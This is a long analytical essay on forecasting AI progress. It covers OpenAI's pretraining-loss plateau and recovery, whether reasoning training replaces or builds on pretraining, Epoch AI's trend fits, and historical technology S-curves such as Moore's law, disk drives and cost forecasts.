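Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that extra labour from AI roughly doubled the pace of progress, and notes that growth in computing power had not accelerated. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun that year and still growing, is less convinced. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the first doubling, because they were too weak then. Like the first, the second may have come from large-scale reasoning training, which would have reached Anthropic a year later.

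None of that evidence concerns pretraining loss at OpenAI, and AI assistance explains the OpenAI record poorly. Doubling research speed would raise the rate from 0.022 a year to 0.044, still far short of 0.156. The timing also fits poorly, since GPT-5.3 came out in early February 2026. OpenAI must have done most of the research behind it in 2025, and as late as March 2026 its agents still failed at most research tasks lasting a few hours. Pachocki describes an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as a future possibility, perhaps as soon as 2027. AI assistance may well explain more of the improvement in later models than in the first ones after the break.

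The remaining possibility is that the measurement produced the shape of the chart. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Toby Ord, whose work on the cost of reasoning came up earlier, has this worry. The post describes it as unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The small size is less of a problem than it sounds, because every model predicts the same text, so an unusually hard passage raises the loss for all of them. The sample's content is a bigger concern. It is all code, so if OpenAI put more code into its training mix in 2026, loss on this sample would fall further than loss on ordinary prose. Later models' training data may also cover more of the software libraries that the code uses.

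A change of tokenizer could have hidden some progress during the plateau. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to split text into fewer tokens, each harder to predict. If it used 5% fewer tokens on this code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score worse, at 0.96 instead of 0.91. In that case, a flat line across the switch would hide an improvement of 0.05, a third of the later fall. A new tokenizer would not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

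The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Loss plotted against computing power | Other companies | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed research landing at once | One step below the old line | No break at the same date | Slower |
| Jump in computing power | New models stay on the old line | A break only where training runs jump too | Slower, unless runs keep jumping |
| AI-assisted research | Each new model further below the old line | A break wherever AI does much of the research | As fast or faster |
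| Measurement artefact | Depends on which text is used | No break on their own tests | No prediction |

Cotra and Denain discuss what further data would help interpret the break. Knowing the computing power used to train each model would separate most of these explanations, and Raschka asks for the same chart with training operations on the horizontal axis. Measuring loss on prose and mathematics as well as code would test whether the break is an artefact, as would scores per character, which don't depend on the tokenizer. Training dates would be better than release dates. OpenAI could supply all of this without training new models, but doing so would reveal more to competitors.

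Capability scores can't replace the missing data. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index rose steadily while loss was flat, so they are a poor guide to loss. The lack of a matching break in either index is therefore only weak evidence that the break in loss is an artefact.

On present evidence, gw's account explains the most. It covers both the plateau and the recovery, fits what Brockman said before anyone had seen the chart, and explains why Anthropic's curve bends less. Anthropic's progress did still accelerate, so both companies may also share a cause, and AI assistance is a reasonable candidate. But the factor of seven compares a recovery with a slump, so it doesn't measure how much AI has sped up research.

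### What a flat stretch can show

Released models show what companies built and chose to sell. For three years OpenAI mostly sold models whose pretraining was no better than GPT-4's. That would have happened if pretraining had reached its limit, but also if large runs had failed for technical reasons, if a better base model cost too much to serve, or if reasoning training offered more improvement for the same money. At least the last two were true.

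Some invented numbers show how far such a record should move us. Suppose that in 2023 someone gave a 20% chance that pretraining was close to its ceiling. A long plateau at one company is certain if so, and has, say, a 30% chance otherwise. After seeing the plateau, they should raise the 20% to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 45%.

That is a real change, and ignoring the plateau would have been unreasonable. Suppose they then learn that a rival's loss kept falling throughout, which has a 10% chance if the ceiling is near and an 80% chance if it isn't. Their estimate drops to about 9%. The rival's record changes the estimate more than three years of OpenAI's record did, and in 2025 nobody outside the two companies could see either.

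Public research also makes it hard to believe that people had run out of ways to improve pretraining. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the best public recipe and the best public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, close to a doubling of efficiency every year. The runs were at most about a millionth the size of a frontier model's, and some of the gains came before the plateau began, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI could have done the same at full scale.

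The reports of November 2024 described models that improved less than their makers had hoped, which is compatible with the scaling law's usual diminishing returns. Good evidence of a ceiling would have required several companies to complete sound training runs with ten times the computing power and find that loss fell by clearly less than the scaling law predicted.

The plateau was still useful for short-term forecasts. Someone who read the reports and predicted that OpenAI's ordinary products would gain little from pretraining over the next year was right, and that might have been all an investor or competitor cared about. The mistake was to treat a forecast for one company over one year as a claim about what the method could do.

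Sutskever's own prediction is harder to judge. He said that pretraining "as we know it" would end, and he named synthetic data as one possible successor. If OpenAI's 2026 models learned mostly from human text, with larger runs and better engineering, he was wrong. If they depended on large amounts of text generated by other models, then pretraining as people knew it in 2024 arguably did end, and a different method, still called pretraining, replaced it. OpenAI hasn't published what data it trained them on.

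## Whether changes of method in AI form separate growth curves

Premise 3 of an envelope forecast is that observers can tell approaches apart, so there is a definite next one. OpenAI's recovery in 2026 shows why telling them apart is difficult, since one could call it either a revival of the old approach or the arrival of a successor. The loss chart is the same under both descriptions, so the choice between them depends on how one defines an approach.

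### Replacement and addition

The economist Giovanni Dosi gave an influential definition of a technological paradigm in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). Borrowing from Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, he described it as a pattern for solving chosen problems, based on chosen scientific principles and materials. He called the path of engineers' ordinary progress within a paradigm a trajectory. Dosi identified a paradigm by the task it serves, the material technology it uses, the physical effect it exploits and the qualities engineers try to improve. For semiconductors, the task was switching and amplifying signals, the material was silicon, the physical effect was the transistor effect, and the qualities included speed and unit cost.

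Jets count as a new paradigm on this definition because they did the same job as propeller aircraft with an engine that produced thrust in a different way. They also replaced their predecessor in a stricter sense, because a jet flies without a propeller and so doesn't benefit from improvements to propellers.

That suggests asking, of any change of method in AI, whether the new method works without the old one and whether improvements to the old one still make the best systems better. The new method has replaced the old one if it works alone and improving the old one no longer helps. If the new method still needs the old one, and improving the old one still helps, developers have added the new method on top.

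The distinction matters because an envelope forecast assumes replacement. If f is the performance of the old approach and g that of the new one, the best available performance under replacement is

max(f, g)

and it can pass the old approach's ceiling only after g does. Under addition, on a scale where gains add up, it is

f + g

and there is no crossover to date. Suppose pretraining can contribute at most 140 points to a capability score, and reasoning training adds 10 points now and 8 more each year. The best models already score up to 150, above the ceiling for pretraining alone, and will keep improving after pretraining stops. Nobody has to replace anything by any particular date.

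### Four candidate dividing lines

People usually divide the recent history of AI at four points: deep networks in 2012, the transformer in 2017, large-scale pretraining soon afterwards and reasoning training in 2024.

| Change | What it displaced | What developers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Deep networks | Hand-designed features for recognising images | Network designs and training methods from the 1980s and 1990s |
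| Transformer | Recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time | Deep networks and the way of training them |
| Large-scale pretraining | Training a separate model from scratch for each task | The transformer, and training on specific tasks as a later stage |
| Reasoning training | Very little | The pretrained model |

Of the changes of method in AI, the one in 2012 most resembles the jet. Before AlexNet, researchers wrote rules for extracting edges and textures from an image, and a program then classified the results. AlexNet learned its own features from examples, and researchers soon stopped designing them by hand. But *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) traces backpropagation (the standard way of training networks) and convolutional networks (AlexNet's type) to the previous wave of AI research. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether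 the S-curve for deep networks starts in the 1980s or in 2012, and the two choices give curves of very different shapes.

The transformer replaced one component. It works without recurrent networks, so it passes the first test. But it is also a deep network, and better ways of training deep networks improve it too. Whether it starts a new curve depends on whether the earlier approach is defined as "recurrent networks" or "deep networks".

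After pretraining was introduced, developers still trained models on labelled examples of a task, but they started from a pretrained model.

Reasoning training is the clearest example of a method that builds on pretraining. A model has to succeed occasionally before reinforcement learning can teach it anything. A model that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. Pretraining makes the model succeed often enough to learn from rewards. Pachocki generalises this, writing that the field's various methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. In Raschka's similar account, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness, the software around the model, lets it apply the knowledge.

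The products fit this description. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains OpenAI's confusing range of models as base models plus various amounts of reasoning training and distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. OpenAI doesn't disclose which base model each product uses, but outsiders can make an educated guess from the product's knowledge cutoff and price.

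Many people nevertheless described reasoning as a new paradigm. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) called the turn to reasoning a "paradigm shift" and warned that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that capability came from larger pretraining runs. Dosi's criteria give this view some support. Reasoning training uses rewards instead of prediction, and it led developers to care about how much a model improves with extra computing power while it answers. The task and the chips stayed the same, so two of the four features changed, and Dosi gives no rule for how many must change to make a new paradigm.

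### Similar base models with different later training

The gap already noted between GPT-4o and o3 is the best evidence that reasoning was an addition. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists the losses of four OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's internal index. The last column gives their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

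| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 (118 to 131) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 (140 to 144) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 (144 to 149) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 (131 to 139) |

Loss describes only the base model, so the nearly equal figures for GPT-4o and o3 suggest that OpenAI built them on the same base or on very similar ones. Comparing them is therefore close to a controlled experiment, in which later training and longer answers account for most of the 22-point difference. GPT-4.5 shows the effect of a better base model. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, fourteen times the difference between GPT-4o and o3, but it scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o.

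On some tests the contrast is far greater. Scores on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, and the version of o3 that OpenAI previewed in December 2024 then scored 75.7%. Willison (2024) quotes François Chollet, who created the puzzles, calling this a "step-function increase". OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles, so part of the jump may reflect practice. A forecaster who saw only these scores would conclude that a new technology had replaced GPT-4o, even though the underlying base had hardly changed.

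If the two kinds of gain are additive, GPT-4.5 with o3's later training would have scored about 137 + 22 = 159 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI never released such a model. GPT-5.5 is the closest, with a loss similar to GPT-4.5's, but it also had another year of improvements in reasoning training. Developers usually change several things at once, so outsiders can rarely measure how much each stage contributes.

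### Epoch AI's comparison of curves

If reasoning models are a separate approach, their scores might follow a separate trend. Epoch AI tested this in April 2026, in the comparison of eight curves mentioned earlier. The comparison used four measures of capability: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indices, one built from mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

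| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|
| Straight line | The pace never changes |
| Two straight lines | Reasoning and non-reasoning models each have their own level and pace |
| Line with at most one bend | The pace may change once, for all models |
| Log-augmented line | The pace rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | The pace rises steadily |
| Power law | Progress follows a power of time greater than one |
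| Exponential | The pace grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | Capability becomes infinite on a finite date |

Epoch AI ranked the curves mainly by how well they predicted the next six months of releases, a criterion it chose in advance. To check that a ranking didn't depend on a single AI model, it dropped the observations one at a time and counted any curve that beat the top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials as a serious rival. It also repeated the analysis on four versions of the data. One included only models that had set a record, and another filled in the days between releases, because frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

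Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate.

In a related analysis, Epoch AI looked for changes in how fast the best score to date was rising. The best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, a speed-up of roughly 90%. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. The earlier pace is less certain because scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

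WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setting that developers haven't focused on in reinforcement learning. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real speed-up could have gone unnoticed. If the result is right, though, the number of approaches a forecaster counts depends on the measure, since ECI shows two trends and WeirdML gives no reason to treat reasoning models separately.

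The timing also fits poorly, because the first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out five months after the break in ECI. In Epoch AI's table, the best score rises from 127 for GPT-4 Turbo in April to 132 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in May, and neither was a reasoning model. Their confidence intervals overlap, so noise may have made the break appear too early. Alternatively, developers may have used more reinforcement learning before anyone marketed a model as a reasoning model.

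The division between reasoning models and other models is blurry. Epoch AI notes that developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and long written reasoning within the same few months, so the "reasoning" label covers at least three changes. Later models without long written reasoning probably benefited from some of them. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2 answered without long written reasoning and scored 140 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in July 2025, five points above o1-preview.

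The winning curve also relies on some hindsight. The first ECI forecasts in the test used models released up to June 2024, when there were no public reasoning models and forecasters had no reason to create a category for them. Epoch AI sorted the models into two groups after seeing that the distinction mattered. That is a legitimate way to explain the past, but nobody could have used the two-line model in June 2024 to predict that a second line was about to start.

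Even a clean split would not show whether a new method replaced the old one or added to it. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, while non-reasoning models have improved by 6 a year. If reasoning training replaced the old approach, it accounts for all 14 points. If it added to the old approach, better base models may supply about 6 of them and reasoning training the other 8. Progress would then continue at about 6 points a year if reasoning training hit its ceiling, and at about 8 if pretraining did. These figures are rough, because non-reasoning models also get some reinforcement learning and developers have put less effort into them. Still, a forecaster who mistook an addition for a replacement would wrongly predict that progress will stop when reasoning training hits its ceiling.

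### Waves in the research literature

Another way to find the boundaries is to look at what researchers produce. Jin and colleagues used a dataset of well-known AI systems built between 1950 and 2023 and modelled the cumulative number as a sum of logistic waves:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Each wave i has its own ceiling aᵢ, midpoint mᵢ and width wᵢ, and a₀ is the starting level. The number of waves was fixed at three to match the usual history of AI, in which two booms preceded the deep-learning boom.

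| Wave | Midpoint | Systems added in total | Approximate span |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 15 | 1950 to 1965 |
| Second | 1993 | 63 | 1967 to 2020 |
| Third | 2024 | 1,665 | 2009 to 2040 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that AI was developing fastest around 2024 and that the current wave will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. The fading refers to the number of new systems each year, since a cumulative total can't fall. In their fit, about 96 notable systems appear each year at the peak and about 10 a year by 2040.

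The forecast is weak because the data end in 2023 and the fitted midpoint falls in mid-2024, which is where Sandberg and colleagues' simulations suggest it would fall whatever the true date. A log-periodic power law fitted the data almost as well, explaining 99.95% of the variation against 99.96% for the three waves. Economists use this curve for financial bubbles, and in it growth accelerates towards a critical date. The three waves imply saturation, while the power law implies an approaching singularity or crash, and the data up to 2023 can't distinguish between them.

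The waves also change when Jin and colleagues divide the same data by type of developer. The third wave peaks in 2017 for universities, in 2021 for collaborations and in 2022 for companies, all earlier than the peak for the total. The three ceilings add up to about 1,190 systems, well short of 1,665, though systems from governments and other bodies might account for some of the difference. The second wave in industry runs from 1950 to 2046, starting before the first wave had properly begun and ending after the third. The fitted waves would not shift this much if they corresponded to real approaches.

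They repeated the exercise with papers posted on arXiv, where researchers share drafts, and found a similar midpoint, in late 2024. But the fit for papers on language puts their peak in early 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the subject became fashionable.

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 7.18 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They counted ideas instead of papers, treating each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun became "stable" when it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two successive years, and it "died" after three years without being stable. They then fitted a separate logistic curve to the number of living ideas for each of three periods, divided at AlexNet and the transformer, and allowed each curve to decline at the end.

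Each breakthrough raised the ceiling on the number of ideas, but a decline followed, modest after AlexNet and severe after the transformer. Lu and colleagues see early signs of another decline under large language models, though they say the period since 2022 provides too little evidence for a definite conclusion. They found a similar cycle in structural biology. They attribute the declines to a successful method attracting so many researchers that the field loses the variety that the next method could come from. Of about 919,000 moves between fields of computer science, 54% were into AI. Dosi argued similarly in 1982 that engineers working within a paradigm fail to see the possibilities outside it.

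The fits are less impressive as evidence for separate S-curves. Lu and colleagues chose the boundaries before fitting anything, so the fitting could not have produced different ones. The period from 2012 to 2017 contains at most six yearly counts, and a curve with six adjustable parameters could closely follow almost any six counts.

Their other measures also give different boundaries. The share of new ideas rose after both AlexNet and the transformer. But the concentration of research on a few topics, measured by the Gini coefficient of keywords (0 if all are equally common, close to 1 if a few dominate), stayed flat through 2012 and began to rise only in 2017. It went from 0.26 to 0.33 over eight years, so by this measure a new period started with the transformer rather than with deep learning.

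Counts like these can show the direction of research. Dosi defined a paradigm by the problems that engineers choose and the solutions they consider, and papers record those choices better than benchmark scores do. A sudden change in vocabulary, or a mass movement of researchers, is reasonable evidence that people have begun working differently.

Paper counts are poor evidence about capability because they give a minor variation the same weight as the original transformer paper. People also write fewer papers about a problem once someone has solved it, so a decline can be a sign of success. The leading companies keep much of their best work secret, so the counts miss it. And researchers who write abstracts with the help of language models may use the same nouns. Jin and colleagues place the peak in 2024, the same year that ECI began to rise almost twice as fast. Both findings could be correct,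 because a field can produce fewer notable systems while each one improves more on the last.

Cumulative counts are also a poor test of premise 3 because a replaced technology stays in the total, so replacement and addition produce the same curve. A count of every type of aircraft ever built would also show the propeller and the jet as two waves, one stacked on the other.

### Drawing the lines after the event

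The studies cover overlapping periods, yet each divides them differently:

| Analysis | Where it draws the lines | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | One deep-learning wave that includes language models | A peak in 2024 and fading by 2040 |
| Lu and colleagues | AlexNet, the transformer and perhaps language models | Shorter cycles that end more sharply |
| Ge and colleagues | Base models and reasoning | Two ceilings, both close |
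| Epoch AI | Reasoning and non-reasoning models | Two rising lines with no ceiling |

Jin and colleagues count language models as a natural extension of deep learning, so in their view the "fundamental breakthrough" had not happened by 2023. Someone who counts them as a separate approach would say that the breakthrough had already happened and that the wave's supposed ceiling no longer applies. The data are consistent with both views.

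This freedom can make premise 3 impossible to refute. At the end of 2024, a forecaster might have said that pretraining was near its ceiling and that further progress needed a successor. When reasoning models then improved rapidly, the forecaster could say that the successor had come. In 2026 Cotra and Denain found pretraining loss falling about seven times faster than before, which looks like a refutation, but the forecaster could reply that the newer models used different data and a different recipe, and so belonged to yet another approach. If progress had stopped instead, that would have confirmed the ceiling.

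People who expect no ceiling can instead define the current approach broadly, as "neural networks trained on a lot of computing power". That definition covers every method in the first table of this section and would cover almost anything developers try next, so each success counts as evidence that the approach has plenty of room left.

Adding curves also makes it easier to fit past data. Four logistic curves have twelve adjustable parameters, and METR's January trend is based on only eleven models. A forecaster who can add a curve whenever progress speeds up can always match the past data, and so learns nothing about the next few years from the fit.

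Forecasters can avoid this problem by defining in advance what would count as a new approach, in terms that others could apply. The forecast "AI will need a new paradigm by 2028" leaves people to decide afterwards what counts as a paradigm. A forecaster who expects the current method to be replaced could instead predict that, by the end of 2028, the most capable model will have been built without first training it to predict text. One who expects only another addition could predict that a method absent from today's models will account for at least half of the yearly gain on ECI, as measured by training the same base model with and without it. Only the developers could run that comparison at full scale, so outsiders would depend on them to publish the results.

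## Whether successive curves add up to a lasting trend

However a forecaster counts the approaches, the date in an envelope forecast comes from premise 4, that the best performance across approaches follows a lasting trend. Such a trend can look like one steady process on a logarithmic chart, but if it is a series of S-curves, its slope depends on how often new approaches arrive and how much each improves on the last.

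### When each approach replaces the last

Suppose each new approach arrives T years after the previous one and repeats its history at g times the level, so its ceiling is g times as high. The record at any date is then g times the record T years earlier, and the envelope's average growth rate is

ln(g) / T

If a new approach arrives every five years and each has four times the ceiling of the last, the record grows at a rate of ln(4)/5, or about 0.28, per year. It doubles every two and a half years and rises 256-fold in 20 years.

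| Each ceiling over the last | Years between approaches | Doubling time of the record |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 5 | 2.5 years |
| 4 times | 10 | 5 years |
| 2 times | 5 | 5 years |
| 1.5 times | 5 | 8.5 years |

The formula doesn't include the speed of progress within each approach. The record looks like a staircase if approaches reach their ceilings quickly and looks smooth if they climb slowly, but it quadruples every five years either way. Measuring the slope during one climb can therefore badly overestimate the long-run trend. For example, if an approach quadruples performance in two years and then stalls for three, performance doubles every year during the climb, which is two and a half times as fast as the envelope.

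The trend is exponential only if each ceiling exceeds the last by the same factor. If the ceilings rise by the same amount each time, as in 100, 200, 300 and 400, the percentage gains shrink from 100% to 50% to 33%, and the envelope is a straight line on a linear scale.

An exponential trend can be hard to sustain. METR's latest doubling time for AI time horizons is 3.6 months. If every approach were already at its ceiling when the next took over, and each ceiling were ten times as high as the last, developers would need a new approach every 12 months to keep up that pace. If each ceiling were a hundred times as high, they would need one every two years. The current approach may still have a lot of room to improve, in which case they don't need a successor yet.

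### When improvements multiply

As argued in the previous section, reasoning training builds on pretraining instead of replacing it, so improvements in AI may multiply. If a better base model makes a system three times as capable and better reasoning doubles that, the system becomes six times as capable. The growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' growth rates. If each factor follows a logistic curve, its growth rate falls as it approaches its ceiling, so the growth rate of a fixed set of factors multiplied together falls from the start, although the decline may be too slight to notice at first.

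Ge, Bastani and Bastani prove a theorem about a special case in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They multiply k logistic curves that have the same growth rate and whose inflection points come at regular intervals. Before any curve nears its inflection point, the product grows k times as fast as a single factor. It then passes through a long middle phase and finally levels off after the last inflection point. In the middle phase, performance is roughly

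exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

where x is time and α is the interval between inflection points. The growth rate is the slope of the exponent, k − x/α, which falls by one each time another factor passes its inflection point.

For example, take four factors that would each double every year if they had no ceiling, with inflection points in years 5, 10, 15 and 20:

| Year | Factors past their inflection point | Doublings of the product per year |
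|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 7.5 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 12.5 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 17.5 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 22.5 | 4 | 0.2 |

The paper's claim that progress "continues exponentially until the final inflection point" is only loosely true. As the paper also notes, the base of the exponent shrinks throughout the middle phase, so the curve bends on a logarithmic chart long before the last factor flattens.

The theorem also treats every factor as growing from the beginning, including those that nobody has invented yet. But reasoning training contributed nothing until people developed it. A product of the kind in the theorem can never speed up, although AI progress did in 2024. A more realistic factor stays at 1 until someone invents the method, climbs to some maximum G, and stays there. The growth rate then depends on how many factors are climbing at the time, so it can rise as well as fall. The regression that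 Ge and colleagues fit to METR's data allows for a factor that starts late, since its reasoning term adds nothing for models without reasoning.

If a new factor arrives every T years and each eventually multiplies performance by G, the long-run growth rate is ln(G)/T. The formula is the same as for replacement, with G in place of the ratio of ceilings. Whether approaches replace each other or multiply, steady exponential growth requires a steady supply of new ones. Ge and colleagues therefore interpret METR's trend as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep coming. They grant that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade but see no guarantee that this will last.

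### Computing before and after Moore's law

The best-known example of a trend that continued as new approaches replaced old ones comes from computing. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, a pattern now called Moore's law. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that Moore's law was only the latest part of a much longer trend. He plotted how many calculations per second a thousand dollars could buy, using machines from 1900 onwards. By his count, the trend had passed through five approaches: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. When one approach had little room left for improvement, the next replaced it, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.

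This is real evidence for premise 4. The five approaches use quite different devices, so the objection that a forecaster can draw the boundaries between them anywhere is weaker here than it is for AI. The measure also makes sense for all five, and someone who predicted in 1940 that computing would outgrow the relay would have been right.

The trend was not constant, though. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) cites two long-term studies of computing that found faster-than-exponential improvement, and suggests that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. Kurzweil also thought that the growth rate was rising. An exponential fitted to the first few decades would therefore have underestimated later progress and predicted the later changes of approach too late.

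The pace also changed within the fifth approach. Sood, James and colleagues (2012) recount in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* that Moore revised his estimate in 1975 from a doubling every year to one every two years, and that a third version, a doubling every 18 months, also became popular. Over ten years, these rates give increases of about 1,000-fold, 32-fold and 100-fold, respectively. People kept using the name "Moore's law" for exponential growth, but a forecaster who needed a date would have had to know which rate to use.

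A chart that covers a century can hide long delays. If the vertical axis spans 12 factors of ten, a machine ten times worse than the trend lies only a twelfth of the chart's height below it. With a doubling every two years, that gap is almost seven years of progress. A successor technology could arrive seven years late and the chart would still look like a smooth line, but the forecast would have failed a company that used it to plan a factory.

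### Disk drives

In two companion papers published in 1992, the business scholar Clayton Christensen tested the S-curve on disk drives, an industry whose products improved quickly for decades. In the first, on components such as the heads that read and write data, he found that components followed S-curves, but the curves flattened at different times in different firms. Some firms got far more performance out of an old component than competitors that had already moved to a new one, and the firms that switched early gained no clear advantage. Christensen suggested that a lack of progress can result from a forecast that a technology is mature, since engineers stop working on something they expect to stop improving.

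The second paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), dealt with architecture, the way the components fit together. New firms had an advantage over established ones in introducing new architectures, but not new components. The typical new architecture was a smaller drive. It stored less than existing drives, so makers of large computers saw it as a step backwards, and the firms that built it sold it to makers of smaller computers. It improved in that market until it could also serve the older one.

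This means that a successor can improve for years in a market that an envelope forecaster's chart doesn't cover, and may then seem to appear suddenly. Not seeing a successor is therefore weak evidence that the trend is about to end. The other finding weakens the case for dating a change by when the old approach flattens, because the flattening depends partly on when firms give up on that approach.

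### Steps instead of smooth curves

In *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution: Strategic Law or Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (2004), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined performance data for 23 technologies and asked whether technologies follow a single S-curve. In a 2005 article on 14 technologies from four markets, they rejected the single S-curve. Performance typically stayed flat for a long time, jumped, and then stayed flat again. Rival technologies sometimes overtook each other more than once, and sometimes never did.

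For example, Sood and James's later paper reports that liquid-crystal computer monitors first passed cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, then lost the lead for a few years, and regained it for good in 2001. An envelope forecast gives one date for the change, but at least two dates, 1996 and 2001, would be reasonable here.

Sood and colleagues turned this pattern into a forecasting method, the step-and-wait model. One part predicts the size of the next improvement and the other predicts how long it will take. Both use the technology's own history and the typical behaviour of other technologies. The data covered 804 technology-years across 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, printers and car batteries. Sood and colleagues hid the last five years of each record, forecast them with several methods and compared the errors.

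| Forecast | Median error using past performance | Median error with added information about the market |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Logistic curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| No change at all | 0.24 | Not applicable |
| Step and wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The step-and-wait model did best. More surprisingly, forecasting no change for five years (third row) beat both the exponential and the logistic curve, probably because many of these technologies did stand still for years at a time. A typical step improved incandescent bulbs by about 12%, and the next came nearly 20 years later.

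This does not justify forecasting no progress, because a median gives little weight to the few technologies that improved enormously, which matter most for an envelope. In fibre optics, a typical step was ninefold and the wait was less than two years. The advantage of the step-and-wait model also depends on how one measures error. With the added market information, its median percentage error was 7%, the same as for the exponential and logistic curves.

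The steps may partly reflect the choice of data. Sood and colleagues recorded the best performance of any product on sale, a measure that rises only when a company launches something better. Steady progress in a laboratory would appear as steps in such a record. The same is true of charts that show only the best AI model released so far.

In the model, a technology's long-run growth rate is the average logarithmic size of its steps divided by the average wait between them. This has the same form as ln(g)/T, but applies to improvements within a technology instead of changes between technologies. For magnetic storage, a typical step was about 42% and came every 15 months. Sood and colleagues report that storage density doubled every 28 months over the whole record, much slower than the 13-month doubling implied by Kryder's law, the storage industry's counterpart to Moore's law.

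Sood and colleagues also found that newer technologies improved in larger steps with shorter waits between them, which supports the view that progress will continue. But where more technologies competed in the same market, the steps were smaller and the waits longer. This was evidence against a possibility they had considered, that competition would produce more breakthroughs. One explanation is that rival technologies divide a limited supply of money and researchers. A field with many promising candidates for the next approach may therefore develop each of them more slowly.

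### How well past trends forecast

Farmer and Lafond ran a much larger test, using production costs instead of performance. They collected cost records for technologies ranging from transistors to beer, picked dates in the past, extended the trend using only data from before each date, and compared the forecasts with what happened. In most of their tests, they used the six years of data before the chosen date to forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies.

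Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the cost changes by a constant average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. In the simplest version, the expected squared error of a forecast is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and K measures how much those changes vary. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from uncertainty about the slope.

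Past trends helped predict later progress. Forecast errors grew with the forecast horizon about as the model predicts, once Farmer and Lafond allowed for good and bad years coming in runs. Some trends broke, but not often or sharply enough to make the forecasts useless. For horizons up to 11 years, the forecasts showed no significant bias in either direction. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though there were fewer long records to test.

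Technologies that improved faster were also more erratic. Farmer and Lafond's fitted relationship implies a volatility, K, of about 0.25 for a technology whose cost falls 26% a year. A forecast based on ten yearly changes would then have the cost falling by a factor of about 4.5 over the next five years. The typical error would be a factor of two in either direction, or 2.4 after allowing for runs of good and bad years. Such a forecast shows the direction of progress clearly but can't say precisely when the technology will reach a particular level.

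After a bad year, the random walk model forecasts only the usual rate of progress from the new, worse level. A conventional trend line treats the bad year as a temporary departure and forecasts a return to the earlier trend. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk's forecasts were better on average, especially over short periods. If they are right, a technology's fall below its trend is no reason to expect faster progress afterward. Someone who argues that a successor must come soon because the record has dropped below the envelope is relying on the trend-line model, which forecast less well.

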